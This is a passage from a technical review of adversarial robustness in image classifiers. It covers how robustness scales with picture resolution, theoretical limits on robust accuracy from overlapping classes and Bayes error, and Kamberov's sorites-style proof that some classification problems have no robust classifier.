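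However, enlarging digits adds no new detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank high-resolution pictures, so they had the same scenes at several sizes. They used VegSeed, which has 15 kinds of vegetable seed, Food-30, which has 30 dishes, and ResynthDB, which has AI-generated pictures that the classifier must attribute to one of ten image generators.

They first estimated how much of the cube each class occupies. For each class they drew the smallest box around its pictures, aligned with the directions in which the pictures vary, and computed λ, where the volume of the box is *e*<sup>−λ*n*</sup>. The table gives the average λ over the classes and, for comparison, the λ of a box around all the classes together.

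| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all classes | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, all classes | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all classes | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

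For VegSeed, the typical side of a class's box shrinks from 0.45 of the full range to 0.05. The classes are increasingly localized, which violates the premise of a bounded peak density. With λ = 0.8, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees adversarial examples only if the attacker can change every value by about half its range, which is enough to turn any picture grey.

The estimates are rough because estimating a box takes more pictures per class than each picture has values, and a 96 × 96 picture has 27,648. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had only 300 originals per class for VegSeed and 500 for Food-30, so they created at least 30,000 by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering them. These pictures probably miss many ways seeds and dishes vary, which makes the boxes too small, especially at high resolution. The box around all the classes also shrinks almost as fast as the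 boxes around single classes. Much of the trend therefore reflects how similar neighbouring pixels are in any detailed picture, and it does not show that the classes move apart.

If localization were enough for robustness, larger pictures should be no easier to attack. To test this, they trained 192 networks, covering four architectures at four resolutions on each dataset. Each network was either undefended or defended by adversarial training, JPEG compression or denoising. They then measured the mean squared change per colour value needed to fool each network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The table shows the square root of that figure, in levels out of 255, and the corresponding total ℓ2 norm for the most robust network at each resolution.

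| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 | Total ℓ2 norm, 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 to 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 to 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 to 1.2 |

On every dataset, attacks on the larger pictures needed a smaller change per colour value. The mean squared change fell about 6-fold for Food-30 and 23-fold for ResynthDB. The total ℓ2 norm of the change still rose, because the larger pictures have 39 times as many values. Concentration of measure with a fixed *U* would predict a constant total norm, and thus a 39-fold fall in the mean squared change. The most robust networks did better than this prediction, but an undefended ResNet-50 on ResynthDB did worse, with a 130-fold fall.

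Attacks could also force a particular wrong label at every resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that, under concentration of measure, choosing the wrong label adds only a fixed distance to an attack. If every label covers at least a thousandth of the cube, an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5 is enough in any dimension, so the added distance should become negligible in relative terms as pictures grow. In the experiments, the targeted attack on VegSeed needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one at 64 × 64 and 2.3 times at 400 × 400. For Food-30, the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6. For ResynthDB, it fell at first but ended slightly higher than it began, at 3.9.

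### Why larger pictures were easier to attack

The theorems' main premise does not hold for these pictures, but the trend the theorems would predict still appears. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not establish whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the data or the networks.

The argument from the proof about enlarged digits also shows that the best achievable robustness per colour value cannot fall as resolution rises. The best Food-30 network for 64 × 64 pictures can classify 256 × 256 pictures if each block of 4 × 4 pixels is averaged first. Averaging never increases the mean squared size of an alteration, so the combined classifier is at least as robust per colour value as the small network. It should withstand changes of about 4.5 levels, allowing for small differences in how the pictures are shrunk. The best network trained directly on the larger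 pictures withstood 2.4, so the networks in the experiment fell short of the best achievable robustness.

The networks for small pictures were usually less accurate on unaltered pictures. Fine detail helps a network to classify, but the network then depends on detail that an attacker can easily change. This matches Ilyas and colleagues' account of features that are useful but not robust. It would also explain why the effect was largest on ResynthDB, where the traces that distinguish one image generator from another are probably faint.

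Part of the trend among the adversarially trained networks may come from their training. The training attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If each step had an ℓ2 norm of 0.01, as in the usual version of PGD, the attack could move a picture by an ℓ2 distance of at most 2 at any resolution. That would be 4.6 levels per colour value at 64 × 64 but only 0.7 at 400 × 400, so the networks for large pictures would have trained against a much weaker attack. Training cannot explain the whole trend, because undefended networks showed it too.

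The number of inputs to the network cannot be the whole explanation either. One of the four architectures used CLIP, a pretrained image model that resizes every picture to 224 × 224 before processing it. Undefended versions of this architecture still became easier to fool as the original resolution rose. The mean squared change needed to fool them fell by a factor of between 6 and 26.

Isoperimetric inequalities can also apply to a network's weights instead of its data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) considers networks with random weights, as they are before training. The input has several positions, such as pixels, with *d* numbers at each. Applying the same rotation to the numbers at every position doesn't change the distribution of a random first layer's responses. For a suitable network with two possible outputs, half of all rotations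 give one output and half give the other. Rotations in many dimensions show concentration of measure, so a small rotation is usually enough to change the output. The required change to the input is at most proportional to the input's norm divided by √(*d* − 2).

This result does not depend on how pictures are distributed, so it also applies to localized classes. But the bound is not useful for colour photographs, which have only three numbers per pixel, and training makes the weights far from random. Daniely's theorem shows that a network can be fragile before training, but it does not explain why fragility persists after training or grows with resolution. Another possible explanation, which the section on human vision discusses, is that networks recognise a class in a much higher-dimensional set of pictures than people do.

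## Overlapping classes and the highest robust accuracy any classifier can reach

Uncertain labels also limit robust accuracy, whatever the geometry of the space. Even without an attack, no classifier is always right about inputs that could belong to either of two classes. An attacker can lower accuracy further by moving inputs from different classes to the same point, where no classifier can tell them apart.

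### Unavoidable error with and without an attacker

The Bayes error is the error of the Bayes classifier on unaltered inputs. For an input *x*, the chance of a mistake is one minus the probability of the most likely label, and the Bayes error averages this over all inputs:

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,1 - \max_k p(k \mid x)\,\big]$$

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) gives the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog. The camera did not record the information needed to tell which animal it is, so no classifier can recover it.

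Suppose each input is a single number and two classes, A and B, are equally common. Both are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their means are −2 for A and 2 for B. The Bayes classifier labels inputs below 0 as A and inputs above 0 as B. It misclassifies the 2.3% of each class that falls on the other class's side of 0.

With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can push every B input below 0.5 and every A input above −0.5 across the boundary, which raises the error to 6.7%. A budget of 1 raises it to 15.9%.

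| Budget ε | B inputs that the classifier gets wrong | Lowest possible error | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | below 0.5 | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| 1 | below 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% |

Moving the boundary would protect one class but expose more of the other. Pydi and Jog (2019) prove in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* that no classifier does better than the boundary at 0 as long as the budget is less than half the distance between the means. At a budget of 2, the attacker can give both classes the same distribution, and the lowest possible error is 50%. At larger budgets, the Bayes classifier does worse than one that always gives the same answer, with an error of 84% at a budget of 3.

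### Pairs of inputs that an attacker can merge

One can prove such a limit for every classifier by finding pairs of inputs from different classes that are at most 2ε apart. In the example with ε = 0.5, an A input at −0.3 and a B input at 0.6 can both move to 0.15, so every classifier gets one of the two wrong.

The more of the two classes one can pair off in this way, the higher the unavoidable error. Finding the best pairing is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here a pair costs 0 if its members are at most 2ε apart and 1 otherwise. If *D*<sub>ε</sub> is the lowest average cost, the lowest possible error for two equally common classes is

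$$R^*_\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - D_\varepsilon)$$

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal first proved this in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019), and Pydi and Jog gave a simpler proof. In the example with ε = 0.5, 13.4% of each class can be paired with points from the other class that are close enough for an attacker to move both to the same input. Any classifier must get at least one of each pair wrong, so its error under attack is at least 6.7%. The boundary at 0 has exactly this error, so no classifier can do better and no larger share of the classes can be paired this way.

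Unlike the theorems based on concentration of measure, this formula needs no special assumption about how the data are spread, and it holds for budgets of any size. It is also useful when some classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs.

With more than two classes, pairs are not enough. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, link every group of inputs from different classes that an attacker can move to one common point. They allow the classifier to answer at random with chosen probabilities. If *q<sub>v</sub>* is the probability that input *v* stays correctly labelled under the worst attack, and *p<sub>v</sub>* is how often *v* occurs, the highest possible robust accuracy is

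$$\max_{q \ge 0} \sum_v p_v q_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in e} q_v \le 1 \ \text{ for every linked group } e$$

The constraint holds because the probabilities of the different labels at the common point cannot add up to more than 1.

If an adversary can move three equally common inputs, one from each of three classes, to the same point, the highest possible robust accuracy is one third. If the adversary can move any two of them to a shared point but not all three, a classifier can choose at random between the two possible labels at each shared point and get a robust accuracy of one half. A classifier that always gives the same label to the same input would still get only one third.

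### Ceilings computed from MNIST and CIFAR-10

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the pairing method to the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST and to cats and horses in CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images from each class. They measured the distance between every two images of different classes, then used a matching algorithm to pair off as many images as possible, with the two images in each pair from different classes and within 2ε of each other.

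In the ℓ∞ norm, the unavoidable error on CIFAR-10 stayed at zero up to a budget of 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. For the digits, it was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, at which point any picture can be turned uniformly grey. In the ℓ2 norm, adversarial training fell short of the highest possible robust accuracy, by more as the budget grew. Training stopped converging at budgets above 3.8 for the digits and 1.5 for CIFAR-10.

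Dai and colleagues extended the calculation to all ten classes and the full training sets. The exact calculation required too much computation, so they computed upper and lower limits on the lowest possible error. The two limits were nearly equal at the budgets researchers normally use. Groups of three or more pictures had little effect. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, CIFAR-10 had 3 million linked groups of three and 10 million of four, but including them did not change the lower limit.

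The table compares the lowest possible error with that of the best certified models at the time.

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Lowest possible error on the training pictures | Error of the best certified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0% | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0% | 80% |

Certified models may be more robust than anyone can prove, so some of this gap may come from the certificates. But Dai and colleagues found a similar gap for adversarial training when they measured its error with an attack. They used TRADES to train a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships), and its error was about 60% at a perturbation budget where the lowest possible error was close to zero. They conclude that current methods have trouble fitting even the training images when there are more than two classes.

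The separation that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes implies that a classifier could reach 100% robust accuracy on the training pictures at the usual ℓ∞ budget, apart from the few pictures they excluded. The best network reaches 74.97% on the test pictures. If the 100% ceiling also applied to new pictures, overlapping classes would explain none of the shortfall.

However, a ceiling computed from a sample is too high on average. Any fixed classifier has the same expected error on a random sample as on the whole distribution, but the ceiling is the accuracy of the best classifier for that particular sample, chosen after seeing its labels. The overestimate can be extreme in high dimensions. Even images labeled at random would have a ceiling near 100%, because images are nearly always too far apart for the allowed perturbations to make two of them identical.

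More data should eventually correct this. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove that the best robust classifiers and attacks computed from samples converge to those for the whole distribution. They also describe how the computed error varies from sample to sample. One result measures this variation around the average across samples, which gives the estimate's noise but not its bias. Another measures the distance from the true value, but only for a smoothed version of the problem. General theory of this kind is difficult outside low dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

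### A limit from estimated class distributions

Zhang and Sun tried to calculate the limit for the distribution the images come from. They reason that a robust classifier must extend each input's label to every point within the perturbation budget. Where these neighbourhoods overlap, the label probabilities at each point become a local average. This averaging, called convolution, never reduces the Bayes error. A budget of 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% on Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. The error rose from 5.39% to 9.66% on Chan, another two-dimensional dataset.

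In the blurred problem, their limit counts every input within ε of the Bayes classifier's boundary as a failure, because an attacker can push it across. It also counts inputs farther away whose label is not the most probable one.

The calculation requires the probability of each class at every point. Zhang and Sun know the formula for these probabilities on Moons. For CIFAR-10, they used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump of probability around each training picture and adds up the bumps. At a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one, they estimated that the highest possible robust accuracy is 67.49%. Their own network reached a certified accuracy of 60.12%. They report that the best published result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, and suggest that the limit explains this slow progress.

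The figure depends strongly on the width of the bumps. An attacker with a budget of 2/255 can merge two pictures only if they differ by at most 0.016 in every colour value, and even the closest CIFAR-10 training pictures with different labels differ by 0.212 in at least one. Narrow bumps would therefore keep the classes apart and give a ceiling near 100%, while very wide ones would make the classes almost indistinguishable. Zhang and Sun used a separate method to put the Bayes errors of CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, at 3.1% to 5.2%. Their unavoidable errors under attack are at least six times as high, and most of that difference comes from probability that the estimate places between the pictures.

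The formula also counts the budget twice, since it blurs the data by ε and then excludes everything within ε of the boundary. For the two normal distributions above, with ε = 1, it gives a highest possible robust accuracy of 80.5%, but the boundary at 0 achieves 84.1%. The formula therefore does not give a true upper limit, even when the class distributions are known exactly.

Later networks make the CIFAR-10 figure hard to believe. The record transformer of Wu and colleagues keeps 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and a smaller budget cannot lower its robust accuracy. For the 67.49% limit to hold, at least 7% of the test pictures would need successful alterations within 2/255 that AutoAttack failed to find with a budget four times as large. That is possible, since AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but Zhang and Sun's limit is not good evidence for it.

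Under a stricter requirement, an input counts as robust only if its own label and those of all its neighbours are certain. Certified accuracy then fell from 60.12% to 54.26% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.24% to less than 0.00001% on Moons. Accuracy on Moons fell so far because its two class distributions overlap everywhere. Every input therefore has at least a tiny chance of belonging to either class, so no input can meet the requirement.

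A weaker requirement is that a classifier resist most, but not all, alterations within the budget. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) proves that uncertain labels still limit accuracy under this requirement. The lowest possible error is at least as high as it would be if the classifier had to resist every alteration within a much smaller budget.

### When the Bayes classifier is itself vulnerable

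The Bayes classifier can be vulnerable to attack even when the Bayes error is low. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares two problems with a Bayes error of zero. In one, the label depends on a single coordinate of a cube, and an attacker limited to ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε succeeds on only a fraction 2ε of the inputs. In the other, this fraction approaches 100% as the number of dimensions grows, as it does for the "bright" and "dark" pictures of the previous section.

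Classes with very different spreads can also make the Bayes classifier fragile. Suppose both classes have mean 0, but the narrow class has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the wide class 1. The Bayes classifier labels inputs within 0.030 of zero "narrow" and all others "wide", with an error of 1.3%. An attacker who can shift each input by up to 0.05 can push every narrow input out of this band, and the error rises to 53%.

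Pydi and Jog's formula for this case gives the best robust classifier, which widens the band to 0.080. Its error under attack is only 5.3%, but the error without an attack rises from 1.3% to 3.2% because the wider band contains more inputs of the wide class. The classes overlap very little here and a fairly robust classifier exists, but it is not the most accurate one.

A mismatch between the data and the attacker's norm has a similar effect. Bhagoji and colleagues study normal distributions with independent features of equal variance under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε. The attacker can erase any feature whose mean is at most ε in size, and reduces the mean of every other feature by ε. Suppose one feature has a mean of ±2, a hundred others have means of ±0.2, and all have a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses all the features has an error of 0.2% without an attack and 10% under an attack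 with ε = 0.2. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has an error of 2.3% without the attack and 3.6% under it. As in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features help only when there is no attack.

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that a Bayes classifier has to be right only where data occur. It has no adversarial examples if the data cover the whole space and errors on altered inputs are judged by those inputs' true labels. But it may give any label in regions without data, and an attacker can move inputs into them. Photographs fill almost none of the cube, so two classifiers with perfect clean accuracy could differ greatly in robustness.

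Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, tested whether real networks fail because the best possible classifier, the Bayes classifier, is itself fragile. They built realistic image datasets from known distributions so that they could compute this classifier, and derived conditions under which it is provably robust, even in high dimensions. Convolutional networks trained on data that met these conditions still learned fragile classifiers. Support vector machines with a radial kernel, which label an image by its similarity to training examples, learned robust classifiers from the same data.

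These datasets had a classifier that was both optimal and robust, and another learning method came close to it, so neither overlapping classes nor high dimension caused the weakness. Richardson and Weiss saw the same difference between the two methods on real images. That evidence is weaker, because nobody can compute the Bayes classifier for real images and confirm that it is robust.

### Robustness to changes that alter the true class

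The limits so far rest on the assumption that an attacked input should keep its original label. When the perturbation budget is large enough to change the input's true class, a classifier that keeps the original label can be wrong.

Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, illustrate this with artificial pictures of 19 by 19 cells. The class depends only on the central cell, which averages 4 in one class and −4 in the other, and every cell has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 5.7 can use it all on the central cell and turn a 4 into −1.7. This changes the true class, so anyone who knew the rule would change their answer too. The budget looks modest because random noise of the same size is hard to see when spread over the whole picture.

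Under the usual definition, no classifier can have an error below 50% against this attacker. Shi and Ding propose adding a second limit, on how far the attacker may move an input in the direction that separates the classes. If the central cell may change by at most 1.2, a classifier that uses only that cell has an error of 0.3%, even though the total budget is still 5.7. However, someone has to specify which changes matter. In this problem, only changes to the central cell do, but no formula identifies the changes that matter in photographs, and Shi and Ding conclude that designers would have to build in human knowledge of the task.

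Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that the problem affects real classifiers. They looked for small alterations that change what people see but not the model's answer. A model that ignores such changes is excessively invariant, as is the classifier that adds 15 to every score in the four-pixel example at the start.

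Researchers took an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, altered digits within that budget and asked people to label the results. The model agreed with the people on 60% of the digits altered by an algorithm, but on only 12% of those the researchers altered by hand. The certificates were valid, but they guaranteed that the model would keep the original label even when the altered image showed a different digit.

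This experiment also shows that ceilings on robust accuracy computed from datasets can be too high. Bhagoji and colleagues found almost no unavoidable error for the digits 3 and 7 at budgets below 0.5, because few 3s and 7s in the dataset are close enough for changes of that size to make them identical. Yet people saw a different digit in most of the pictures altered by hand with a budget of 0.4. An altered picture can clearly belong to another class without resembling any picture in the dataset, so distances between existing pictures understate how much the classes overlap.

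Training with a larger perturbation budget makes a model ignore more changes, including some that matter, while training with a smaller budget makes it react to more changes that don't matter. No single budget for all pictures can avoid both failures if changing a 3 into an 8 takes fewer pixels than some harmless change of background.

### How much of the shortfall these limits explain

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy is about 25 points below 100%. If Zhang and Sun's separate estimate of the Bayes error is right, uncertain labels on unaltered images account for at most about 5 of those points.

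In the human test by Bartoldson and colleagues, label-changing perturbations accounted for roughly 7.3 of the 26.3 points of accuracy that the network lost, because those attacked pictures no longer showed their original class. A picture that is already ambiguous needs little alteration to change class, so this figure probably overlaps with the 5 points for uncertain labels, and the two should not be added.

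Even the 7.3 points are not a strict limit. A classifier could still give an unrecognisable picture its original label, and it is forced into an error only if the attacker can produce the same picture from another class. On the other hand, AutoAttack searches for pictures that fool a network, so an attacker who tried to change the true class instead, as Tramèr and colleagues did with digits, might succeed more often at the same budget.

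On this evidence, overlapping classes explain roughly a quarter of the shortfall on CIFAR-10, and the rest comes from mistakes on pictures that people can still recognise. Overlap probably explains a much larger share for MNIST at a budget of 0.4, where the budget itself is the main problem.

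## Ambiguous classes and the proof that some problems have no robust classifier

A series of pictures can lead from a dog to a cat in steps too small to notice. A classifier that calls the first picture "dog" and the last one "cat" must change its answer somewhere in between, so it gives different labels to two pictures that people cannot tell apart. George Kamberov of the University of Alaska Anchorage developed this observation into a proof that some classification problems have no robust classifier. A simpler argument about boundaries contains the main idea.

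### Every classifier changes its answer somewhere

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that no classifier is robust at every possible input unless it gives every input the same label. Suppose a classifier labels one input "dog" and another "cat". However small the attacker's budget ε is, the straight line between the two inputs can be cut into pieces shorter than ε. If every piece had the same label at both ends, the two inputs would have the same label. So at least one piece has different labels at its ends, and an attacker can change the label by moving the input from one end to the other, which is within the budget.

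Their example classifier takes a single number. The training examples 0, 0.3 and 0.4 have label 0, while 0.7 and 1 have label 1, and the learned boundary lies at about 0.6946. The classifier labels all five examples correctly, and changing the input 0.7 by less than 0.0054 does not change the predicted label. At the boundary, an arbitrarily small decrease in the input changes it.

The argument assumes only that the inputs form a connected space, meaning one without gaps, and it places no conditions on the classifier. Turnbull and Čevora (2023), in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, state this in topological terms, showing that a classifier with two labels can be stable around every input only if the space falls into at least two separate parts. Pixel values are whole numbers, so there are gaps between images, but the argument still works if the attacker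 can change a pixel value by one. Izza and Marques-Silva tested networks with discrete inputs, allowed a change to only one feature, and found a change of label in every experiment.

The conclusion that efforts to certify robustness are futile goes too far. A certificate is a proof about one input, and it stays valid however the classifier behaves on others. The argument rules out only a fixed perturbation budget within which every possible input keeps its label. Robust accuracy is less demanding because it is measured only on test images, so a decision boundary far from all of them does not lower it.

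Turnbull and Čevora accept that unstable inputs matter little if they are rare. They expect such inputs to become rarer as resolution rises, because a ball of fixed radius fills a share of the cube that shrinks toward zero as the dimension grows. But a boundary passes through an enormous number of these balls, and in the earlier example of "bright" and "dark" pictures, nearly every random picture lies close to the boundary. The argument proves that unstable inputs exist but doesn't establish how common they are.

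### Doppelgängers and chains

In *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, Kamberov (2025) considers whether a person can detect a change to an input, instead of limiting the change's size under a norm. Following the philosopher Timothy Williamson, Kamberov calls two inputs indiscriminable to a person at a given time if that person cannot then acquire or use the relevant kind of knowledge that they are distinct. A Doppelgänger of an input is a different input that is indiscriminable from it. A regular classifier always gives an input and its Doppelgängers the same label.

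This criterion covers changes that a limit on the norm would exclude. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that faint noise leaves a picture looking the same, but that some unnoticeable changes are not faint noise. A slight rotation can change many pixel values greatly. Like the prediction-change definition of an adversarial example, the criterion does not depend on the true labels, so a classifier can fail it without making a mistake.

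Indiscriminability is symmetric, so if A is indiscriminable from B, then B is indiscriminable from A. It need not be transitive, because A may be indiscriminable from B, and B from C, while A and C look different.

Now take a chain of inputs in which each is a Doppelgänger of the next. A regular classifier must give the first and second inputs the same label, the second and third the same label, and so on to the end:

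$$x_0 \approx x_1 \approx x_2 \approx \dots \approx x_n \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{label}(x_0) = \text{label}(x_n)$$

The two ends of the chain may look nothing alike. If a classifier gives them different labels, Kamberov finds the failure by following the chain to the last input with the first end's label. That input and the next one are indiscriminable but have different labels.

Chains divide the inputs into groups, where two inputs are in the same group if a chain links them. A regular classifier must give every input in a group the same label. Conversely, any classifier that does this is regular, because Doppelgängers always belong to the same group.

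If there are *p* groups, a regular classifier can use at most *p* labels. A problem with *m* labels is well defined, in Kamberov's sense, if some regular classifier uses all of them, which is possible exactly when *m* is no larger than *p*. The definition has to require every label to occur because a classifier that always returns "cat" is trivially regular. When *p* is finite, and swapping the names of the labels does not count as a new classifier, the number of regular classifiers that use all *m* labels is the number of ways to sort *p* groups into *m* non-empty classes, a Stirling number of the second kind. With four groups and two labels, there are seven.

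### Lights that differ by less than ten per cent

Kamberov's main example uses Weber's law, the rule that the smallest change people notice in a stimulus is a fixed proportion of its strength. Suppose lights have intensities from 1 to 10 and people notice only differences of at least 10%. A light of intensity 3 then looks the same as any light between about 2.73 and 3.3.

Anyone can tell a light of intensity 1 from a light of intensity 10. But if we start at 1 and make each light 9.65% brighter than the one before, we reach 10 in 25 steps, each too small to notice. Similar chains link every light in the range to every other, so there is only one group. A classifier with the two labels "dim" and "bright" must therefore give different labels to some pair of lights that look the same. If its boundary is at 3, it labels the light at 2.75 in this chain dim and the next one, at 3.02, bright. Training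 cannot remove the problem, because the proof covers every possible classifier.

Kamberov also defines the perceptual distance between two inputs as *n*/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of steps in the shortest chain between them. Doppelgängers are ½ apart, the lights at 1 and 10 are 25/26 apart, and inputs in different groups are 1 apart. On this scale, an input's nearest neighbours are its Doppelgängers, however much their pixel values differ.

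The theorem guarantees a failure but gives no failure rate. With the boundary at 3, only lights between 2.73 and 3.3 have a Doppelgänger with the other label. If intensities are spread evenly from 1 to 10, these are about 6% of all lights. *Golyadkin's Torment* (Kamberov, 2024), a longer technical report on the same work, does a similar calculation for intensities that follow half of a bell curve. With a 10% threshold and a boundary at 1, the result is about 8%, and no attack that uses only Doppelgängers can succeed more often than that.

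### Problems with separate groups

A problem can be well defined if its inputs split into groups that are never confused with each other. In one example from *Golyadkin's Torment*, the inputs again fill an interval, but Kamberov assumes that nobody confuses a value up to some point *b* with a value above it. If *b* is 5, the lights up to 5 form one group and the lights above 5 form another. The only regular division into two classes has its boundary at 5, and every other classifier with two or more labels separates some pair of Doppelgängers.

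The stipulation is artificial because it makes lights of 5 and 5.001 distinguishable, while 5.001 and 5.4 still look the same. A gap in the inputs is a more natural way to get the same effect. If every light has a brightness from 1 to 4 or from 5 to 10, no chain can cross from one set to the other, because 5 is 25% brighter than 4.

Another of Kamberov's examples covers all numbers, with Weber's law applying separately to positive and negative ones. Two numbers are indiscriminable if they have the same sign and differ in size by less than 10%, so 1,000,000 and 1,050,000 are Doppelgängers despite a difference of 50,000. Zero has no Doppelgängers. This gives three groups (the negative numbers, zero and the positive numbers) and three regular ways to divide them into two classes. One of these separates the negative numbers from the rest. It gives −0.001 and 0.001 different labels, so it is fragile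 for every ε by the boundary argument, but it is regular by Kamberov's criterion because the observer can tell these two numbers apart.

Whether a problem is well defined in this sense depends on the inputs, the observer and the number of labels, but not on what the labels mean. Suppose the lights run from 1 to 4 and from 5 to 10, and the task is to pick out those above 7. The two-label problem is well defined, but its only regular classifier puts the boundary between 4 and 5, which does not solve this task. A particular task must therefore meet a stricter condition, that no chain links two inputs whose correct labels differ.

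### The sorites paradox

The chain of lights is a version of the sorites paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The argument is that one grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains do not make a heap either. For the lights, a light of intensity 1 is dim, and any light that looks the same as a dim one is also dim, so a light of intensity 10 is dim.

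Philosophers call a word tolerant if it still applies after any sufficiently slight change. A regular classifier must be tolerant in this sense, with "slight" meaning unnoticeable. It is puzzling that a word like "heap" could fail to be tolerant, because nobody can point to the grain that makes a heap. The same failure in a classifier isn't puzzling, because a classifier is a fixed function and anyone with access to it can find its boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "line-drawing" version of the sorites paradox, which concludes that some item in the series is the last one to which the word applies. Kamberov's search for the last input with the first label has the same form.

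People may avoid the problem by letting their labels depend on the comparison they are making. *Notes to Sorites Paradox* (Raffman and Hyde, 2025) describes how speakers judge ages in pairs. They call someone aged exactly 65 "old" when comparing that person with someone a day older, but "middle-aged" when comparing the same person with someone a day younger. Speakers give both people in a pair the same label and change labels only between pairs. An image classifier cannot do this if it always gives the same picture the same label, regardless of earlier inputs.

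### Whether indiscriminability is transitive

If indiscriminability were transitive, the two ends of every chain would be indiscriminable, so all the inputs in a group would look alike. Lights of 1 and 10 would then belong to different groups, and dividing lights into two classes would be a well-defined problem.

Most philosophers since Nelson Goodman's *The Structure of Appearance* (1951) have denied that looking the same is transitive. Chuard and Corry's *Looks Non-transitive!* gives the example of three beige paint chips in a hardware shop, where the first looks the same as the second and the second looks the same as the third, but the first and third look different. Deutsch's *Intentionalism and intransitivity* (2005) draws the same conclusion from a longer series of colour patches. Crispin Wright argued for it from gradual change, in which many unnoticeable alterations add up to a noticeable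 one.

Graff (2001), in *Phenomenal continua and the sorites*, defends the view that looking the same is transitive. If two things look the same and one looks red, then the other surely looks red too. If each patch in a series from red to yellow looked the same as the next, it would follow that the yellow patch looks red. Graff keeps the principle and concludes that such a series must contain two neighbours that look different.

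Speaks (2009), in *Intentionalism and phenomenal continua*, notes that if long series of this kind are possible, then so is a series of only three members. The short series contains the starting patch, the first patch that looks different from it, and the patch just before that one, which goes in the middle. In the chain of lights, 1, 1.096 and 1.202 form such a series. Speaks considers it much less obvious that three such experiences could exist than that a long series could.

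Chuard and Corry reply that three patches can violate transitivity without violating the truism, since all three may look red even if the first and third are visibly different shades. They add that one visible step in a series of thirty patches is enough to block the paradox, and that other parts of the series could still contain non-transitive triples.

This second reply bears on Kamberov's theorem because the theorem needs an unbroken chain from one class to another, and a few triples of paint chips do not establish that. If every chain had to cross even a single visible step, the inputs would split into two groups. In *Perceptual Indiscriminability*, de Clercq and Horsten (2004) offer a stronger argument for unbroken chains, which is that our limited powers of discrimination and a plausible assumption about the physical world together imply that such chains are possible.

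Graff's thesis also concerns how things look, while Kamberov's definition concerns what a person can tell apart. Someone shown pairs of lights that differ by 0.1%, one pair at a time, will fail to tell any pair apart, whatever the right account of appearances is. That is enough for Kamberov's purposes, so the non-transitivity of pairwise judgements is one of the safer premises of the argument.

Kamberov sees a significant difference here between people and neural networks, because indiscriminability is transitive for networks. But the comparison uses a stricter test for networks: two inputs are indiscriminable only if they produce exactly the same activations in some layer. Exact sameness is always transitive. If the test allowed small differences in activation, as the 10% threshold does for people, indiscriminability would generally not be transitive for networks either.

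### Which inputs count

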